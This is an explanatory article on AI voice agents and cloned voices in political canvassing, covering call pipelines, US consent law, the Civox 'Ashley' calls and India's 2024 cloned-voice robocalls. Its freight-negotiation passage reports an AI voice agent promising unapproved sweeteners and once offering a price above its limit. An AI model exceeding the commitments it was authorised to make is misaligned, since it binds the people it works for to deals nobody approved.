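# AI voice agents in political canvassing, robocalls and telephone outreach

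## How an AI phone call works and which basic rules it meets

An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation. It recognises speech, composes a reply with a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and speaks it in a synthetic voice. Political campaigns have used these agents to canvass voters by phone. Fundraisers and scammers also use synthetic voices, sometimes to converse and sometimes only to read out a fixed message.

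Automated political calls were in use long before AI voice agents. In 2006 the political scientists James Gimpel and Daron Shaw tested recorded calls on a sample of 463,529 Republican voters in Texas, according to *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, a summary by the economics research centre J-PAL. AI allows a call to respond to what the person says, in a voice that may be invented or copied from a real person.

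### Four kinds of call

- A human caller, paid or volunteer, talks with whoever picks up.
- In a recorded human message, a person reads a script once and a machine plays the recording to everyone who answers. This is the classic robocall, an automatically placed call that plays a prerecorded or artificial voice.
- A recorded synthetic message is also a robocall, but software made the voice from a written text. The listener still cannot get an answer.
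- In a live conversation with an AI voice agent, the software composes each reply during the call, so no two calls need run alike.

Voice agents also differ from interactive voice response, the older phone menus and automated surveys that follow a fixed script. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites earlier research in which 24% of respondents broke off an automated survey partway, compared with 2% with a human interviewer. That research doesn't show whether a system that can converse would keep more people on the line.

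### One conversation, step by step

An AI phone call starts with a list of names and numbers, which a campaign exports from its voter database and its calling software sorts. CallHub's *Political Robocalls*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells such software, advises campaigns to separate cellphone numbers from landline numbers before dialing, because the law treats the two differently.

Someone also has to write the agent's instructions, called the prompt. *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney, 2025) describes how this was done for a health survey at the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers wrote a prompt around 33 questions and gave it, with the phone numbers, to an agent from Bland AI, which placed the calls and stored recordings and transcripts. A campaign's prompt would contain the candidate's positions, the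 questions for voters and the limits on what the agent may promise.

Once the voter speaks, a detector determines whether they have finished. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, the language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and most practical spoken systems used it as of early 2026, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). A developer can swap any stage without touching the others, but the delays from each stage add up.

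Delay matters because people answer one another very fast. Across ten languages, the most common gap between one speaker's turn and the next is between 0 and 200 milliseconds. No cascade is nearly that fast, so designers aim for a tolerable delay. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on voice agents in health care, sets a budget of roughly one second: 150 to 300 milliseconds to detect the end of the turn and recognise the words, about 500 for the language model to start replying, and another 100 to 200 for the first sound of the synthetic voice.

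Measured waits are longer. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, had a program play the same recorded lines of a Mexican truck carrier to three agents that were negotiating freight rates. They timed each reply from the listener's end. In the two cascades, built with the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, the median wait was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds, and one reply in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds. Part of the wait came from the task, because an agent lost about a second whenever it had to consult another program, for instance to check a price, and two replies out of three required this. A canvassing agent that mostly recites positions would need fewer such checks. But even the replies without one took 1.8 and 2.1 seconds, and the test left out the telephone network, which adds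 more delay.

It is harder still for an agent to know when to stop talking. Listeners constantly murmur "uh-huh" or "ok" to show that they are following, without wanting a turn to speak. With default settings, the Pipecat agent stopped talking at 26 of 28 such murmurs and the LiveKit agent at 21 of 22. The language model then received the murmur as the carrier's answer. The carrier had not accepted 5 of the 12 deals that the Pipecat agent registered in this part of the test, or 7 of the LiveKit agent's 13. These are small counts from 15 calls per system, and developers can change the defaults. In a canvass, the same fault could record a polite "mm-hm" as a pledge of support.

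Both cascades also got around 13% of spoken sums of money wrong, compared with only 5 or 6% of all words. When the carrier corrected "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred", the recogniser usually dropped the five hundred, and the language model continued with the wrong figure. A fundraiser who takes pledges by voice agent would want a confirmation step.

In the NIH survey, a second language model read each transcript after the call, worked out the answer to every question and sent the results to a database. It got 98% of the answers right, although 7.7% of the words in the transcripts were wrong. The test conditions were favorable, with eight participants, mostly from the research group itself, playing invented characters. Commercial systems extract more. In *AI Outbound for Political Polling in 2026*, Shankaran, the founder of the voice-agent seller CallSphere, describes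 software that rates the sentiment of each transcript, classifies what the person wanted and assigns a score, so every call yields a row of data. This row may be as useful to a campaign as the conversation, since the campaign can use it to decide whom to call again.

### Models that work on sound directly

Some newer models do not use this chain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of the company's voice products. ChatGPT's original voice feature used such a chain. Its successor used a single model to take in and produce sound, but it still worked in turns and treated silence as the end of a turn, so it could start talking when the user paused briefly to think. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning that it processes incoming sound while it speaks, and it selects many times a second whether to talk, wait or yield. In September, OpenAI opened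 it to outside developers, with support for phone calls, according to the company's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

GPT-Live, the third agent in the freight test, had a median wait of 2.4 seconds, which was shorter than Pipecat's, but the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero. By the model's own timestamps, it began to answer after 0.8 seconds, close to the figure OpenAI advertises. Most of the remaining wait was the time the audio took to travel through OpenAI's service and back. GPT-Live did better at listening. It got under 3% of the amounts wrong, and when it resumed after a murmur, it mistook the murmur for an answer in 1 of 19 cases, compared with 10 of 26 for Pipecat. It also filled waits with short utterances such as "let me check".

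GPT-Live's fluency came with less control over what it said. It often started to speak before the program that checked its offers had replied. In 61 of 77 calls it mentioned at least one sweetener that the checking program had not recorded, three to four times as often as the cascades did. It also once offered a price above the maximum. A campaign that chose GPT-Live for its smoother conversation would run a greater risk of its agent promising something nobody had approved.

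### What a voice clone needs

Any of these synthetic voices can be a stock voice or a clone, a voice made to sound like a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) explains that early cloning methods needed a large collection of recordings of that person, while current systems train once on many speakers and then need only seconds of the target's speech. A program called a speaker encoder converts the sample into a list of numbers, the speaker embedding, which captures how the person sounds. The synthesiser uses that list to turn any text into speech in that voice.

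A noisy or very short voice sample degrades the copy, and background sound can leak into it. Embeddings also capture a person's rhythm and emotion less well than the basic sound of the voice. Good samples of public figures are easy to get because clean recordings of their speeches are online.

A related technique, voice conversion, starts from speech instead of text and makes one person sound like another. A human caller can use it to speak in someone else's voice, which makes the distinction between human and synthetic callers less clear.

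Access to custom voices depends on the supplier. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's GPT-Live uses preset voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. Developers must apply to OpenAI for custom voices. In a cascade, the builder can connect a voice-cloning service at the last stage without changing the other stages.

### What a call costs

A plain recording is still the cheapest automated call. J-PAL puts the Texas messages of 2006 at about five cents each. An AI conversation costs more but, on most estimates, far less than paid human labour. In a study published in 2025, Kaiyrbekov and colleagues paid $30.15 for 40 survey calls, or about 75 cents each. OpenAI has charged five cents a minute since September 2026, so four minutes of talk cost 20 cents, but it bills separately for the language model that does the reasoning behind the voice, according to the model's price page, *GPT-Live 1*.

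The available cost comparisons between AI and human callers come from companies that sell the AI. *What an AI Voice Agent Actually Costs — and Saves*, from the Australian vendor VocPhone, gives $0.28 to $0.60 for a routine four-minute AI call in 2026, against $3 to $7 with a human agent. CallSphere's *Cost-Per-Resolution* gives $0.15 to $0.50 for AI against $4 to $8 for humans in the same year. Both describe customer-service centres. A campaign with volunteers pays no wages for its calls, and neither vendor accounts for the harm done when an agent annoys a supporter. AI is probably cheaper than a paid phone bank, but these figures are weak evidence of how much cheaper.

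### The number on the screen

A phone call usually passes through several companies. The originating provider puts it on the network, intermediate providers may carry it onward, and the terminating provider delivers it to the person who answers. The caller's number is sent with the call as data, and callers can falsify it, which is called spoofing. Spoofing is sometimes legitimate, such as when a business displays its main number on calls from individual desks. Scammers use it to impersonate someone the listener trusts.

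The American countermeasure is called STIR/SHAKEN. The provider that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature and a grade of A, B or C. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the US, explains the grades in its May 2026 proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*. An A means that the provider knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified that right. A C covers calls for which it can establish neither, such as those it passes on from abroad. The recipient's provider checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide which calls to block or label as suspect.

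Caller ID authentication does not cover the voice, so an AI agent calling from a number its operator properly rents can receive an A-level attestation even if it uses a clone of a senator's voice.

The grade is weak evidence even about the number. The FCC quotes an industry figure that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, but an illegal call can come from a number the caller rightfully holds, and then the A is correct. Stronger evidence comes from the American Bankers Association, which found that more than half of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of banks, retailers and health-care providers had an A or a B. The fake Joe Biden robocalls in New Hampshire in 2024 also carried an A. Many calls have no signature, partly because the system works only on internet-based phone networks. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, by TransNexus, a company that sells anti-robocall software,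 puts coverage at 54.8% of calls. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, the three grades together came to 41.7%.

### The basic consent rule

The main US law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Under the TCPA and the FCC's regulations, the rules for political and other noncommercial calls depend mainly on whether a person or a machine speaks and whether the call goes to a cellphone or a home landline.

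| Who or what speaks | Call to a cellphone | Call to a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| A person who dials by hand | No TCPA consent requirement | No TCPA consent requirement |
| A prerecorded or artificial voice | The caller must already hold the person's prior express consent | The caller may ring three times in any 30 days without consent and must offer an opt-out |

Renaud and Scott (2016) describe the exemption for hand-dialled calls in a law-firm note. The landline limit is newer and took effect on 20 July 2023, according to Venable's *New FCC Robocall Rules for Nonprofit and Political Calls Begin July 20* (2023). AI voices fall in the table's lower row because the FCC has counted them as "artificial" since a 2024 ruling, as explained in its consumer guide, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*. CallHub tells campaigns that an AI voice needs prior written consent on home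 lines too, but the FCC's guide permits political robocalls to landlines without consent.

The FCC requires consent for calls that an autodialler places to cellphones, even when a live person speaks. CallHub sells a system in which a worker clicks to start each call, and argues that the system therefore falls outside the legal definition of an autodialler.

Robocallers must also identify themselves at the start of the message and give a telephone number during or after it. An AI agent can do both without telling the listener that it is a machine. A person who has consented to calls can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, including by asking aloud during a call. A voice agent that mishears "don't call me again" therefore creates a legal problem for the campaign.

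The cellphone rules are the main constraint for most campaigns. CallHub warns that purchased voter lists commonly include cell numbers whose owners never agreed to automated calls. A volunteer can dial those numbers by hand, but an AI agent cannot lawfully call them.

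## Ashley and the AI callers of US campaigns

Shamaine Daniels' run for Congress in Pennsylvania appears to have been the first campaign to let an AI voice agent talk with voters. Daniels, an immigration lawyer and Democratic member of the Harrisburg City Council, had lost to the Republican incumbent, Scott Perry, in 2022 and wanted a rematch. Over a weekend in December 2023, after weeks of testing, an agent named Ashley phoned people likely to vote in the coming Democratic primary.

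Ashley came from Civox, a start-up that Ilya Mouzykantskii and Adam Reis had founded that September, according to PoliticsPA's *PA-10*. The founders said Ashley ran on more than 20 AI models, some open-source and some proprietary, but would not name them. They also would not say whether any came from OpenAI or the other large companies whose rules restricted political campaigning, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by iNFOnews.

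### What voters heard

After giving its name, Ashley introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer for Shamaine Daniels' run for Congress". It spoke in a slightly metallic female voice and told people that it was recording the call. Civox gave more than one reason for the voice. PoliticsPA describes it as a reminder that the caller was a machine. The founders also told the Associated Press that people in their own tests liked it better than more realistic voices, but the company gave no figures from those tests.

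Tong and Coster (2023) report in Reuters' *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* that Ashley used each voter's profile to steer the conversation towards issues the person was likely to care about. It could speak more than 20 languages, which the campaign thought useful in a district with many refugees. It answered questions about Daniels' positions and about Perry. When it had no answer, it offered to have a person get in touch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world*. Campaign staff could read the transcripts afterwards, look for common themes and contact voters themselves.

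Journalists who tried Ashley found that it handled politics well. Politico's *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller* reports that it stayed on script in test calls. In a demonstration for the Associated Press, it gave Daniels' positions on health care and education accurately and coped with pointed questions about Perry, pausing for a few seconds each time. It did worse on other subjects, and in a conversation about snacks it described Cheetos as "known for being both delicious and health-conscious". Mouzykantskii said this was unlike what voters had experienced, since Civox had tested Ashley far more on politics than on nutrition.

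The campaign reported mixed reactions from voters. Some had a thorough conversation, but many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated phone line. One recipient, 63-year-old David Fish, told Reuters that he could tell at once the caller wasn't human and liked that it "didn't try to fool me". Daniels' spokesperson, Joe Bachman, said that nothing could replace live conversations and that voters would need time to get used to the technology.

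The number of calls is uncertain. Daniels announced more than 1,000 completed calls, while Civox spoke of thousands. Both may be true, since many people don't pick up or hang up early, but neither figure comes from an outside count. Mouzykantskii told Reuters that Civox intended to make tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of the year, less than three weeks away, and to reach six digits "pretty soon". Reis predicted that within a year most Americans would have spoken with an AI, knowingly or not.

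### The argument over Ashley

Daniels argued that Ashley let a candidate without large donors reach many voters early, while still working out policies. Neither Daniels nor Civox disclosed the price, but Mouzykantskii said it was well below that of paid human callers and above that of "dumb robocalls".

Other people who sold technology to progressive campaigns were wary. Betsy Hoover, a founding partner of the investment firm Higher Ground Labs, said that most advisers were steering campaigns away from AI personalities in the 2024 cycle because voters already had too little trust in politics. Mike Nellis, who ran the digital agency Authentic, thought there was too little data to say whether the calls would motivate anyone. He also worried about privacy, because the system held sensitive information about voters along with their replies. Civox answered in general terms that it protected the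 data in line with industry standards.

Ashley's privacy problem is hard to separate from its appeal. Tech Policy Press described interviews in which Mouzykantskii and Daniels were both enthusiastic about the technology's democratic potential. Unlike a volunteer's calls, every conversation with Ashley could be transcribed, and a language model could summarise more transcripts than any campaign would have time to read. A voter might reasonably expect a volunteer to forget most of a conversation. Ashley did announce that it was recording, but voters would not necessarily guess that software might analyse what they said.

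Wasim Khaled, the head of Blackbird.AI, which helps businesses protect themselves against AI threats, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that developers could not foresee everything callers might try, and that hackers might set out to make the campaign look bad. A mistake like the harmless Cheetos remark would do harm if it were about an opponent or a polling date.

Mouzykantskii planned a committee that could force him to disclose anything worrying about Civox. He also did not intend to take venture capital, which might tempt him to put profit ahead of ethics. He asked for regulation and warned that competitors would build callers that sounded human and hid that they were AI.

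### What became of the calls

When Ashley started calling, Tong and Coster reported that none of the federal rules on campaign calls applied, on the view that a personalised conversation was not a robocall. That view held for about two months, until the FCC ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI voices count as artificial, as reported in ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*. Because the ruling interpreted a law already in force, Ashley's calls to cellphones arguably needed consent from the start. None of the Reuters, Associated Press or Inquirer reports mentions the campaign asking for consent.

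Daniels lost the primary in April 2024, finishing third of six with 8,773 votes, or 14.4%, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania's 10th Congressional District election, 2024 (April 23 Democratic primary)*. Janelle Stelson, a former television news anchor, won with 43.7%. Two years earlier Daniels had won the nomination with 52.6%, but against a single opponent. The result is very weak evidence about whether Ashley's calls won votes. To measure that, the campaign would have had to leave a randomly chosen group of voters uncalled and compare them with the voters it called. Neither Civox nor the campaign published any measured effect.

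Civox supplied at least one more campaign, that of Peter Dixon, a candidate for Congress. Dawn's *AI bot ‘Jennifer’ calling California voters for Congress hopeful* reports that a caller named Jennifer telephoned California voters for him. Dixon said he was "terrified" of what AI might do to jobs and of its use in fraud, but he wanted Americans to write the rules for it before China did. There is no sign that Civox came near the volumes Mouzykantskii had forecast. The entry *Civox Ashley* in Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology, now marks the project as "put to rest" but gives no date or reason. The FCC ruling may have contributed, but that is a guess.

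### A mayor's borrowed languages and a rival caller

In October 2023, two months before Ashley, New York Mayor Eric Adams told reporters that the city was sending robocalls in which a clone of his voice spoke languages he does not know. The calls promoted events such as job fairs in Spanish, Yiddish, Haitian Creole, Mandarin, Cantonese and several other languages, according to *NYC Mayor Uses Voice Tech for Multilingual Robocalls* (Klie, 2023). City officials put the cost at about $32,000, and the cloning software came from ElevenLabs, The Decoder reported.

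These were recorded messages from a city government, so nobody could reply and nobody was asking for votes. They didn't disclose that AI had made the voice or that Adams speaks only English. *Eric Adams' revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin* (Izaguirre, 2023) quotes Adams as saying that people stop him "on the street all the time" to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. This is only an anecdote from the man who commissioned the calls, but it is about the only evidence of their effect. Besides advertising jobs, the calls seem to have improved the mayor's image.

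Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog group, accused Adams of making "deep fakes of himself" at the taxpayer's expense. Cahn agreed that the city should make announcements in residents' own languages, but he objected to pretending that the mayor spoke them. Hiring someone who spoke Yiddish or Mandarin would have avoided that pretense. Adams replied that he had to run the city and speak to people in languages they understood.

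A spokesperson said the calls had reached more than 4 million residents since March 2022, according to Benzinga's *New York City Mayor Eric Adams Speaks Every Language On Phone Calls*. Adams revealed the clone 19 months after that date, so the total may well include ordinary recordings. Izaguirre's report does not cover whether the city had consent for its calls to cellphones.

Civox soon had a competitor on the left. VotivateAI was a joint venture between an AI start-up in Louisiana and a spin-off from the technology division of the Working Families Party, a small progressive party. Its calling agent worked from a general description of the campaign and did not need an exact script. In *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work*, published a week before the FCC ruling, Sifry (2024) found the agent far more versatile and human-sounding than Ashley after listening to a three-minute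 recording supplied by the company. Sifry named no campaign that had used the agent on voters.

Sifry raised a problem that better technology would make worse. AI callers might free volunteers to knock on doors, or campaigns might stop recruiting volunteers. A volunteer phone bank is at least evidence that some people support the candidate enough to give up an evening. With AI callers, Sifry wrote, a rich candidate with no real following "could buy an army of these things".

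### Few signs of AI phone canvassing in 2026

In April 2026, more than two years after Ashley, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported that AI agents that would phone voters to persuade them were still "on the horizon", citing one Republican operative. There seems to be no public record of a named US campaign running a conversational AI phone programme in that November's midterms.

Vendors offered the service. According to a press release carried by Mammoth Times (2025), a product called Colloquy Agentic AI could place up to one million calls a day for campaigns. This is the seller's claim about capacity, and it does not show that anyone received such a call.

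Campaigns did use AI for other work. In a survey of political consultants, 64% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats said they used it every day in their work, Axios reported. Campaigns used it largely behind the scenes, for jobs such as opposition research and summarising what human canvassers had heard from voters, according to Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026).

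Some phone programmes may have escaped notice. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, sellers of AI texting said their clients did not like to go public, both to protect a competitive advantage and because they didn't know how voters would react. Buyers of AI calls would have the same reasons for silence. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) says Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly scorned data-driven strategy while relying heavily on it, and warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not come to light until 2027 or later. Still, a large calling programme would be hard to hide, because any of the thousands of strangers it reached could record it.

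### Campaigns turned to text

AI held conversations with voters in 2026, mostly in writing. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. NPR also reported that 5 to 10% of people respond. Both figures can be right if each person received several messages, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations. Of those who respond, 10 to 20% exchange ten or more texts, and Santalucia said that some had talked to the agent for hours.

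The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political group, hired the start-up Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The messages supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, and invited questions about Taylor's record. The sender introduced itself as "a virtual assistant", which is less direct than Ashley's "artificial intelligence". The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received a text and over 10,000, or about 1%, responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The outreach took less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

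Taylor won by a wide margin, so the messages are unlikely to have decided the outcome. As with Ashley, no published comparison shows what effect they had. Ten thousand conversations may still be worth the cost to a campaign, particularly because Convos also reports the most common questions and frustrations.

Tom Carroll, co-founder of Convos, said that, unlike ChatGPT, the system relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts. He was probably describing the facts it is allowed to draw on, because a program that can answer free-form questions in any language, as Carroll also says it can, is almost certainly built on a general language model. Restricting its source material reduces invented answers but doesn't rule them out.

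Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, reaching about half that number by July. Candidates with misgivings also took up the practice. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to let local people block new data centers, but he used chatbots to text voters that autumn, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. He called it probably the most complicated decision of the campaign.

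The campaigns and groups that have publicly acknowledged using AI to converse with voters, by phone or text, are mostly on the Democratic side: Daniels, Dixon, Defend Our Courts and Parsi. Yet people in the business told Axios and NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster. Republican campaigns may mainly use AI for other work, or they may say less about their AI conversations with voters.

### Why text went first

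The law is probably the main reason. A text has no voice, so the consent rule for artificial voices does not apply to it. Long before chatbots, campaigns had also found a way around the opt-in rules for automated messages. In peer-to-peer texting, software does most of the work but a person stays involved in the sending. Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts* described both parties using it in 2020. AI fits into this system. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

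AI callers face fewer legal restrictions on landlines, but landlines are disappearing. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, said that live phone banks had shrunk along with landlines, and that texting expanded greatly in 2020, when campaigns were struggling to reach voters in other ways. By 2026 campaigns had the tools, the lists of cell numbers and the staff habits for texting.

Text is also much easier to do well. Carroll promises an answer within 30 seconds, which is quick for a text message but too slow for a phone call, where even a three-second silence feels wrong. A text agent doesn't have to work out whether a murmur means yes or risk mishearing a number. The voter can also come back an hour later and reread the answer.

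Jessica Alter, who chairs the Democratic-leaning group Tech for Campaigns, argued that AI is a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate". Justice, whose company sells texting services, considers it unethical to let generative AI communicate with voters. He thinks a disclaimer would help a lot but would also defeat the purpose of texting, which was to put voters in touch with people. Carroll, by contrast, thinks personal outreach by AI will work only if campaigns are open about it.

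### Asking for money

Fundraising seems well suited to AI callers, which can ask for a specific sum, respond to doubts and ask again, and the campaign can measure how much they raise. Civox mentioned donors alongside voters in its pitch, and The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Ashley's calls could help bring in donations. Nobody reported how often Ashley asked for money or whether anyone gave.

That brief mention is the closest thing to a documented case. No US party or charity appears to have announced, under its own name, a fundraising drive using conversational AI callers and reported how much it raised. Charities face the same consent rule as campaigns. Past donors who have agreed to such calls would be the easiest people to approach lawfully, but fundraisers have good reason to be careful with them, because a clumsy call could lose the charity more than the one gift it sought.

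Scale to Win, an established firm that does organising and fundraising for progressives, has decided against generative AI even in text. Its co-chief executive, Nathan Rifkin, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits, because a chatbot can give false information and people can goad it into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's name.

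## Cloned politicians' voices in India's 2024 election

Indian parties used synthetic voices in campaign calls on a larger scale than any US campaign has reported. The 2024 general election ran in seven phases from April to 1 June, and close to a billion people could vote. Politicians from rival parties paid companies to clone their voices for calls that greeted voters by name and asked for their support. The fullest account is WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024), which draws heavily on interviews with people who sold the service.

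### Whose voices the calls used

In April 2024, Shakti Singh Rathore recorded about 15 minutes of talk in front of a green screen in Ajmer, Rajasthan. Rathore was a local politician and a volunteer for Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), but was not standing for election that year. The content of the recording hardly mattered because Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose firm Polymath was making a digital clone of Rathore, mainly needed a sample of his voice. Jadoun planned to use it in videos and calls to 300,000 potential voters around Ajmer, in which Rathore would seem to talk to each person about issues they cared about.

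A BJP app called SARAL showed Rathore a list of thousands of local people who had received government benefits. He said the data came "from the party", and WIRED calls it a grey area whether parties should have it.

Other companies worked on a much larger scale. For state elections in 2023, a firm called iToConnect placed 20 million calls in Telugu for 15 politicians, including a serving chief minister (the head of a state government). Some of the 30-second calls asked for a vote, while others only wished the person a happy birthday or a good religious holiday. In 2024 the same firm placed 25 million calls in two weeks in the southern states of Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. In Delhi, the Aam Aadmi Party used what the digital-rights group SFLC.in calls "blasters", in which an AI version of the candidate's voice greeted people by name.

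Permission for these clones was sometimes incomplete or unclear, though people usually describe them as authorised. In Tamil Nadu, IndiaSpeaks Research Lab telephoned voters in the cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa, a former chief minister who died in 2016, to endorse a candidate. Her party had approved the calls, but her relatives had not. Elsewhere, a clone of Modi endorsed a local candidate in hundreds of thousands of calls. Its makers had built it from speeches available online, and WIRED mentions no agreement from Modi. If he gave none, the calls used his voice without consent, as the fake New Hampshire call did with Biden's.

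### Most of the calls were recordings

Most of the Indian calls were what WIRED called "one-way blasts", robocalls that could not answer the listener. Their new feature was that they addressed each voter by name, since a voice clone can read out the same script with a different name at the start of each call.

Jadoun also tried to build an AI voice agent that could converse as Rathore, using a cascade built around a language model from the French company Mistral. In a demonstration for reporters, it answered late, pronounced Indian words in an English way and made things up. At one point it kept repeating the same phrase whatever the question. Jadoun's trials with voters went no better, and in one call the agent spoke so loudly that it seemed to be screaming. Firms with million-dollar projects also considered such agents too unreliable to speak for prominent politicians.

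Diggaj Mogra, whose consultancy oversees the BJP's 20,000 call-centre operators, also said that AI sellers had delivered much less than they promised. He still wanted AI to take over routine calls to the party's own workers, such as asking whether their posters had arrived, and hoped to reach 100,000 such calls a day in state elections later that year.

Some accounts make conversations sound more common than this. In *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, Shukla (2024) wrote that voters were getting calls about local problems from leaders who "never made the call". Shukla also quoted Jadoun describing his product as a two-way agent, but Jadoun was showing a sample at the time. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* also reports that parties hired developers to build conversational bots, but doesn't say how many voters talked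 to one. The large Indian figures therefore cover recorded messages and are little guide to how voters would respond to a caller like Ashley.

### Where the figure of 50 million comes from

The most commonly quoted figure is more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began in April. It comes from a single source, which WIRED identifies only as one of India's largest business messaging operators. Such a company would be well placed to see this traffic, but it would also gain from making the market look big. No regulator or outside researcher has published a count to compare with its figure.

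Later writers have often repeated the 50 million figure without its attribution. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*, from 2026, states it twice as fact. An August 2025 opinion piece in Deccan Herald took it from another newspaper. These repetitions add no evidence for the figure but make it look better established than it is.

iToConnect's own total gives some support. If one firm placed 25 million calls in two states, 50 million across the country is quite believable and might even be low. The comparison is loose, however, because different parts of India voted weeks apart. Some or all of iToConnect's two weeks may fall after the two months that the operator was describing. And iToConnect was also reporting on its own business.

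Fifty million calls is only about one for every 19 of India's 968 million eligible voters, and the calls went to a smaller share of voters if some were called more than once. Nobody has said how many people picked up. This may be why people who followed the campaign closely were unimpressed by the scale. Nilesh Christopher, who co-wrote the WIRED report, told New Lines Magazine that 2024 was "the year of AI experiments" and that India had not yet had a true AI election. Aroon Deep, a technology journalist at The Hindu, said that parties had piloted AI in some constituencies. These accounts are consistent with tens of millions of calls if a few states and a few suppliers accounted for most of them.

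### About two cents a person, or less

Abhishek Pasupulety, an executive at iToConnect, said that a call from a human call centre cost about 4 rupees (just under 5 US cents at the time), eight times as much as an AI call. By that estimate, an AI call cost about half a rupee (0.6 cents), and the difference over the firm's 25 million calls comes to more than $1 million.

Rathore gave a higher price, saying his AI outreach reached about 1.2 million people for about $24,000, or two cents a person. His campaign used videos as well as calls, so the price of a call alone can't be worked out from these figures. Small buyers also have to pay for the clone itself. Jadoun charged 60,000 rupees ($720) for a voice, which adds about a quarter of a cent per person for 300,000 voters, the audience he was preparing for around Ajmer.

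Both prices are far below the 15 to 60 cents that vendors quote for an AI call to a customer-service centre. Those calls are conversations that need a language model running throughout, while the Indian firms only had to generate a short recording and play it. Ordinary robocalls without names were cheaper still, but one provider told WIRED that people stayed on the line longer for personalised ones.

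The calls probably made up a small part of Indian spending on campaign AI. At half a rupee each, 50 million calls would cost about $300,000, while a common estimate for all authorised AI material in the election is $50 million. Like the call figure, this estimate has been repeated from source to source. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, cites it from an essay by Vandinika Shukla and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who describe it only as an estimate.

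### The argument over authorised clones

The Schneier on Security essay *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* makes the best-known case for what the parties did. Shukla and Schneier concluded that campaigns had mostly used AI constructively, to "better connect with voters", rather than to produce the flood of disinformation many people had feared. India has 22 official languages and hundreds of others, so a candidate who speaks only one or two can't address many constituents directly. A voice clone can speak to them in their own languages, and can reach rural and poor voters whom politicians seldom visit. Shukla and Schneier hoped this contact would eventually become a dialogue in which voters could tell their representatives what they needed.

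Consultants who sold the calls said rural voters felt honoured to hear from someone important. After iToConnect's calls in 2023, people turned up at party offices delighted that the candidate had phoned them and known their name. They did not know they had been listening to an AI. The party workers did not know either, and rang iToConnect in confusion.

This story is the main evidence both that the calls worked and that they deceived people. The voters were pleased because they believed a politician had rung them personally. Sam Gregory, who runs the human-rights organisation Witness, told WIRED that "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception". He thinks the politician's consent is not enough if the voter doesn't know. He accepted that the line between engaging voters and deceiving them is thin and depends on what people are used to. Voters have learned that a letter with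 their name on it may come from a machine, but they are less likely to expect that of a familiar voice on the phone.

Defenders of the clones can cite evidence that the feared falsehoods were rare. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, published 258 fact-checks from March to the end of May 2024, and only 12 concerned AI-made images or videos, according to New Lines Magazine. *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) found that only about 1.1% of the images in a large collection of WhatsApp messages donated by users in the state of Uttar Pradesh were AI-made, and that these were overwhelmingly benign. But neither result covers phone calls, which leave no public post to check. Fact-checkers would also have little to correct in a birthday greeting if only the speaker's identity were false.

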